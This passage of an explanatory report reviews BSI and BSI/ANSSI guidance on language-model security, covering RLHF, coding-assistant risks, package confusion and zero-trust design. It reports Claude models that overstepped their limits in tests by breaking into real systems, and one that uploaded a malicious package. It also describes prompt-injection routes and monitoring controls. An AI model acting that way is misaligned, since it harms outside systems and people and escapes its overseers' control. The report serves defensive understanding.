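The guidance doesn't eliminate the risk either. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the BSI's warning that even leading providers struggle to defend their models against these attacks. The Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention organisation, writes that the collection of countermeasures isn't meant to be complete and that its value depends heavily on the individual case. The organisation expects the attacks to develop as fast as the models.

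### Alignment and the model's own conduct

Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. The BSI devotes one countermeasure to it, M15 in version 1.1, which mostly covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model on those ratings to predict what people will approve of, then use it to adjust the first. The BSI advises using trained and trustworthy raters, and considering several independent ones so that no single person's bias determines the ratings.

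In version 2.0, the BSI changed the heading of the countermeasure, now M8, from "AI Alignment" to "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". It had called alignment "crucial" for upholding ethical standards in version 1.1, but in version 2.0 it says more modestly that RLHF "can assist" with this. Even so, it lists RLHF in the table as reducing 17 of the 28 risks, including all seven kinds of misuse. An attacker can also poison the evaluation model (R20).

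The BSI acknowledges that a model may still deviate from human standards after this training. It asks users to judge whether the deviations would cause problems in their own application and, if necessary, to train the model further. The town hall could make this judgment for frequent deviations. A few hundred test letters should reveal whether the chatbot is ruder to people with foreign names, but they would not reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000 letters or only when the model has unusual powers. RLHF has a similar limit when people rate only finished answers, because a rater may learn nothing from a polite report about what an agent did to produce it.

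The scheme covers several risks from a model's own conduct, including inventing facts, producing biased text, writing insecure code, and mistaking a sentence for an instruction and ordering something nobody wanted. These are all errors in an output or in the reading of an input. No entry covers a model that understands its task and pursues it by unacceptable means, hides what it is doing or resists being switched off. Alt and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of deceptive language models, but only when discussing backdoors that an attacker has planted.

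Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that fall into this gap, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

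No attacker was involved, and the models' mistake went well beyond misreading a sentence. An organisation that followed the BSI's list of risks would probably not have anticipated this one. The BSI's countermeasures would have been more useful. Limited rights (M17) would have kept the models off the internet, and monitoring (M19) might have caught them early. The omission is understandable because the BSI was writing about IT security, and in January 2025 few authorities were planning to let a model act on its own for hours.

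### How the judgement on malware has aged

In version 1.0, the BSI also thought that language models could make it easier for inexperienced attackers to write malware, although the code the models produced usually resembled code that was already public and sometimes contained errors.

Version 1.1 was more reassuring. Alt and colleagues saw "no evidence that LLMs have led to a noticeable increase in malware". They wrote that a successful attack takes broad, up-to-date knowledge of programming, cybersecurity and computer science, and that generative AI could hardly make up for a lack of it. They repeated the paragraph word for word in version 2.0, nine months later.

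The BSI itself wrote that it is very difficult to prove afterwards that a model generated a piece of code. If so, the lack of evidence was only weak reassurance from the start. But the point about expertise was reasonable in 2024, because a beginner might get a working virus from a chatbot and would still have to deliver it, hide it and control it remotely.

By 2026, models could do much of this themselves. In tests by the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, in three of ten attempts. In one of the four Claude incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Distribution was one of the steps that the BSI had thought required expertise. Specialists ran these tests, so they don't prove that a beginner could do the same. But much of the knowledge that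 the BSI had called the limiting factor was now in the model, so this part of its judgement no longer holds.

The claim about the amount of malware is harder to check. The BSI's latest threat report came out on 19 November 2026, according to *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026) on GRÜN DIGITAL, a blog by Green politicians. It covers July 2025 to June 2026. The BSI raised its rating of the IT security situation from "tense" to "tense to critical" in its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). Attackers now need an average of only eight days to exploit a new vulnerability, according to the dpa report *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit*. A year earlier they needed nearly two months, according to mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026).

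mailbox, an email provider that advertises its security, attributes the faster attacks largely to AI. This is plausible, since a model that finds a flaw and writes the matching attack tool would shorten the time in just this way. But the figure measures speed. It can't show how much malware there is or how much of it a model wrote. Nor can a survey by Bitkom (2026), in which 82% of companies were certain or suspected that attackers are using more AI, because it records only what companies believe.

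The BSI changed its assessment slowly. In slides from November 2025, Pasbrig, of its statistics and situation unit, still listed AI-assisted attacks under "outlook". By August 2026 the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service expected increasingly capable models to worsen the threat, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026). The old paragraph is still in version 2.0, under R14, so an organisation that bases its risk analysis on the paper should rate that risk higher than the text suggests.

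## The joint papers with France's ANSSI on coding assistants and zero trust

The BSI's general paper addresses every use of generative AI, so it can't cover any one in depth. The BSI and ANSSI also wrote together about two narrower subjects, programming with AI and the design of systems built around a language model.

BSI and ANSSI published *AI Coding Assistants* on 4 October 2024. ANSSI (2024) describes it as a set of recommendations for managers and developers, with particular attention to shared services accessed over the internet. A coding assistant is a language model that writes program code, often from inside the developer's editor. The developer describes a function or starts writing one, and the assistant offers a top suggestion and several alternatives. The paper covers only professional software development (BSI and ANSSI, 2024). It leaves out questions such as whether generated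 code breaches someone's licence, because they have no direct connection to security.

### The risks and who has to act

The first risk BSI and ANSSI discuss is that developers may leak confidential information through their inputs. For example, a developer at a firm that makes appointment-booking software for doctors' surgeries might paste 200 lines of code into a chatbot to find a bug, using her private account and including the key to the patient database. Depending on the contract, the provider may train its next model on that code.

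The agencies want management to ban private accounts for company work and offer a better alternative, such as a company account with clear terms or an open-source model on the firm's own servers. Without one, developers who are used to an assistant may keep using it in secret. The agencies also advise developers to keep keys and details of the firm's infrastructure out of their prompts.

BSI and ANSSI next discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. An assistant words a flawed solution as fluently as a good one, and a beginner may not see the difference. The agencies say employers should train staff to question the answers, and they suggest that teams analyse generated code together, along with the prompts that led to it. They also worry that programmers will lose the skill to judge code, and they want programmers to be able to keep the business running without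 AI after an incident. However, none of the measures they list under this heading has programmers practise working without the assistant.

The third risk is insecure code. An assistant asked to protect stored passwords may suggest MD5, an outdated method that runs so fast that a thief with a copy of the database can try huge numbers of guesses. The model learned this from old programs in its training data. Developers have to review and understand the code and run automatic tests. Security teams can add their own reviews, and the firm can use vulnerability scanners or a second chatbot to check the assistant's code for flaws.

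Responsibility for dealing with supply-chain attacks depends on the route. The firm and its developers must deal with software packages that the model invents. Providers are mainly responsible for indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a package's documentation. They can stop the assistant from displaying images from unknown servers, because a request for an image can carry stolen data out. Manufacturers must also protect their training data from poisoning. The firm can reduce its own risk from poisoning by checking the code, permitting only approved packages and isolating the development environment. It should also record which assistants and libraries it uses, so it can later check whether an attack affected it.

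Finally, extensions let an assistant act on a developer's behalf, with access to things like log files and emails. The firm should limit them and check how they interact with its development and production systems. BSI and ANSSI gave extensions only a short paragraph and two measures. This part probably most needs expanding now, because coding agents routinely do what assistants in 2024 needed extensions to do.

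### The four key recommendations

BSI and ANSSI put four recommendations at the front of the paper:

- AI coding assistants are no substitute for experienced developers, and unrestrained use can have severe consequences for security.
- A company should do a systematic risk analysis before it introduces the tools, and assess whether it can trust the provider and any third parties.
- If development teams become more productive, the company has to scale up quality assurance to match.
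- Developers should generally check and reproduce generated code.

"Reproduce" here is probably a literal translation of the German "nachvollziehen", which means to follow how something works. Developers would gain little by retyping the same code, and elsewhere in the paper the agencies ask them to review and understand it.

BSI and ANSSI recommend that companies using coding assistants increase their capacity to review code, either by hiring more reviewers or by using AI to make the existing ones faster. Suppose a company's ten developers used to produce 100 changes a week, and two security specialists reviewed 50 each. With an assistant, the developers produce 150. If review capacity stays the same, each change gets two thirds of the attention it used to get, or 50 changes a week go unreviewed. BSI and ANSSI also recommend a trial phase in which the company tracks figures such as the amount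 of new code and the security team's workload, which would reveal a shortage of reviewers early.

### The evidence available in 2024

The best-known figure in the paper comes from a New York University study. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022) tested the assistant GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios and found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced. The rate was about 39% among the top suggestions, so a developer who took the first one was hardly any safer.

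Pearce and colleagues built the scenarios around a list of the most dangerous known software weaknesses. The 40% is therefore how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code when a task carried a risk of one of those weaknesses. It doesn't mean that 40% of the booking firm's code would be vulnerable, because much of that code would draw calendars and sort names, where there is less to get wrong. The study also tested only the 2021 version of Copilot.

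For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave security-related programming tasks to 47 participants, of whom 33 had an AI assistant and 14 did not. The participants with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe it was secure. BSI and ANSSI add that the assistant suggested insecure libraries even where the documentation warned about them.

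Most participants were students, the control group was small, and the assistant ran on an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a professional team. The overconfidence is more worrying because it undermines the agencies' main safeguard. A developer who believes the code is secure will probably check it less carefully, which is a good reason to have someone else review it.

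The package study is by far the largest of the three. A package is ready-made software that developers download and build into their own, and a package hallucination is a model's recommendation of a package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The samples contained 2.23 million references to packages, of which 19.7%, or about 440,000, were hallucinated.

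The average combines a rate of about 5% for the commercial models with one of about 22% for the open-source models. The rate also varied with the programming language and with settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. BSI and ANSSI mention that the models differed a lot but don't give the separate rates, which matter for their suggestion to host an open-source model locally to keep confidential code in-house. With the models of 2024, a firm that did so would have reduced its risk of leaks but probably encountered more invented packages.

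### How package confusion works

When a coding assistant invents a package, the developer who tries to install it gets an error message and looks for another. The invented name becomes dangerous when an attacker publishes a package under it, because the installation then succeeds and no error message warns the developer.

| Step | Recommended measure that interrupts it |
|---|---|
| The model writes code that uses a package that doesn't exist | None that the firm can take |
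| An attacker registers the name in a public registry and adds malicious code | None that the firm can take |
| A developer installs the package | Checking the generated code; checking the package's age, use and activity; a list of permitted packages |
| The malicious code runs on the developer's computer | A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment, which limits the damage |
| The firm delivers the package to customers inside its own product | A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all components, which helps the firm find affected versions afterwards |

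The list of permitted packages is the strongest of these measures because it blocks any unapproved package, however plausible its name, even if nobody is suspicious of it. But someone has to approve every new package, and under a deadline that person may approve a few without checking them properly. The plausibility check takes less work but is easier to defeat, since an attacker can register a name months in advance or inflate the download figures.

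BSI and ANSSI assumed that a developer would read a suggestion and decide whether to use it. An agent can write the code, install the package and run the result before anyone looks, so developers' checks may come too late. The permitted list and the sandbox still work as long as the agent can't change them.

### Productivity since 2024

BSI and ANSSI were sceptical of the marketing claim that coding assistants make developers more productive. They cited a provider's survey in which developers felt more productive the more suggestions they accepted, and another study that found no significant time saving, although participants liked the assistant. They found no conclusive evidence of higher productivity and called for a comprehensive, independent study.

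In 2025 METR, a US research organisation that tests AI models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. The study supports the agencies' doubts about surveys. It does less to settle whether assistants improve productivity, because it had only 16 participants, and developers who know their code that well are the users an assistant can help least.

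The result was also soon out of date. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published by METR in February 2026, reported on a second trial. Developers who had returned from the first trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR considered the data unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half the work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the true gain was probably larger.

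Another controlled trial examined the loss of skill that BSI and ANSSI feared. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and they weren't significantly faster at the task. The test came right after the task, so it can't show how skills change over years. But the result suggests that a firm that gives beginners an assistant may end up with fewer people who can check the assistant's output.

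### Checking code that a model mostly wrote

The advice that developers check generated code suited a tool that completed a few lines at a time. Citing a securities filing, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. Each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, so an engineer who spent an hour a day reading her new code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours to read a day's code at the same pace.

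Few companies have gone as far as Anthropic, which makes the model and has a strong incentive to use it. But the advice stops working at that volume, because nobody can follow every line. People have to choose which parts to read and rely on automatic tests, scanners and other models to check the rest. BSI and ANSSI had listed all of these as additional measures. A second model from the same family as the first is a weaker check than it appears, because it may overlook the same mistakes.

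The BSI and ANSSI recommendation on quality assurance has held up better. It calls only for a company's capacity to review code to grow with its output, whatever review method it uses, and a 45-fold increase in output makes that more urgent.

### Labelling AI-written code

BSI and ANSSI also thought it "might be beneficial" to flag AI-generated blocks of code and document the tools used. Security testers could examine those blocks more closely, and outside auditors could use the information, for example when certifying a product.

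The federal government doesn't require this of its own suppliers. According to Hesse, it told the Bundestag in October 2026 that the EVB-IT, the standard terms for public IT contracts, currently don't specifically require suppliers to disclose which parts of a program an AI wrote. The government has a generally positive view of coding assistants because they can speed up development and improve quality. ITZBund, the federal IT service provider, has additional contract clauses for sensitive software, and its staff are supposed to receive training before they use an assistant.

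The agencies only made a suggestion, so the government is not breaking a BSI rule. There is also a practical argument against a duty to flag code. If a model wrote nine tenths of a program, labeling all of that code hardly helps a tester decide where to look, and it is unclear how to label a function that a model wrote and a developer then changed.

Documenting the tools is more useful. If someone were found to have poisoned a popular coding model for three months, an authority that knew which suppliers had used it, and when, could have the affected parts checked within days. Otherwise it would have to ask every supplier and hope they had kept a record. Requiring suppliers to log models and versions would add little burden and avoid the argument about who wrote which line.

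### Zero trust for systems built on language models

"Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust", dated 11 August 2025 in ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications*, is about the system around the model, whereas the coding paper is mostly about what people should do with a model's output. In a zero trust design, the system trusts no user, component or input by default and checks each access. Under the older approach, anyone who passes the initial check can reach everything inside.

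Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a Colombian university's catalogue, gives the paper's subtitle as "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". The agencies assume that attackers will use evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and they concentrate on the application, which its operator can change, unlike the model. They set out six principles. For the town hall chatbot that answers complaints about parking fines, they could mean the following:

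- Authentication and authorisation: the chatbot can open only the case that the clerk is working on, and only while she is logged in.
- Input and output restrictions: a filter removes invisible text from incoming letters and blocks any draft that contains a link to an unknown website.
- Sandboxing: the chatbot opens attachments in an isolated environment with no connection to the residents' register.
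- Monitoring, reporting and controlling: if the chatbot suddenly requests 500 files, the IT officer gets an alert and can switch it off.
- Threat intelligence: when another town reports a new trick, the IT officer tries it on the chatbot.
- Awareness: clerks learn that a letter can contain instructions meant for the chatbot.

This approach suits language models because some of the safeguards still work when the model fails to recognise an attack. If an attack in a letter makes the chatbot request a neighbour's file, the register blocks the request because the file doesn't belong to the clerk's case.

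The safeguards are much weaker when an attack stays within the model's permissions, as in the BSI's example of the manipulated web page summary. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot write that the town hall has cancelled the fine, only a clerk who knows the case and reads the draft would notice.

BSI and ANSSI therefore don't promise that the six principles make a model trustworthy. In Kühn's *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025), a set of slides on its joint papers, the BSI calls blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human supervision. ANSSI's web page *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) likewise recommends that people supervise critical decisions and that the system's decision-making be transparent.

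This is stricter than the BSI's general paper, under which operators "can" add a confirmation button. It also conflicts with the reason many organisations want agents, which is that nobody has to watch them. The word "critical" allows some exceptions. A town hall could let the chatbot confirm on its own that a letter has arrived and still have a clerk approve every decision about a fine. But the operator has to decide which actions are critical, and since the agencies prescribe no particular technologies, it also has to choose the filters and the sandbox. An experienced system architect can do that, but a small town hall would probably need a supplier and would again have to rely on the supplier's word.

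### Two papers with more partners

For the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, ANSSI led a short analysis of the cyber risks of AI, which the BSI and agencies from 17 other countries co-signed. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* advises organisations to match an AI system's autonomy to the risk, to map its supply chain and to be able to keep operating in a reduced mode without it. The signatories also asked policy-makers to support the development of security evaluation and certification based on shared standards.

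In May 2026 the G7 cybersecurity agencies published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, in a work stream led by the BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN (G7, 2026). According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an SBOM maps an AI system's supply chain, its components and their dependencies, so that operators can react faster when one of them is found to be vulnerable. The guidance is voluntary, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), but it may help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act.
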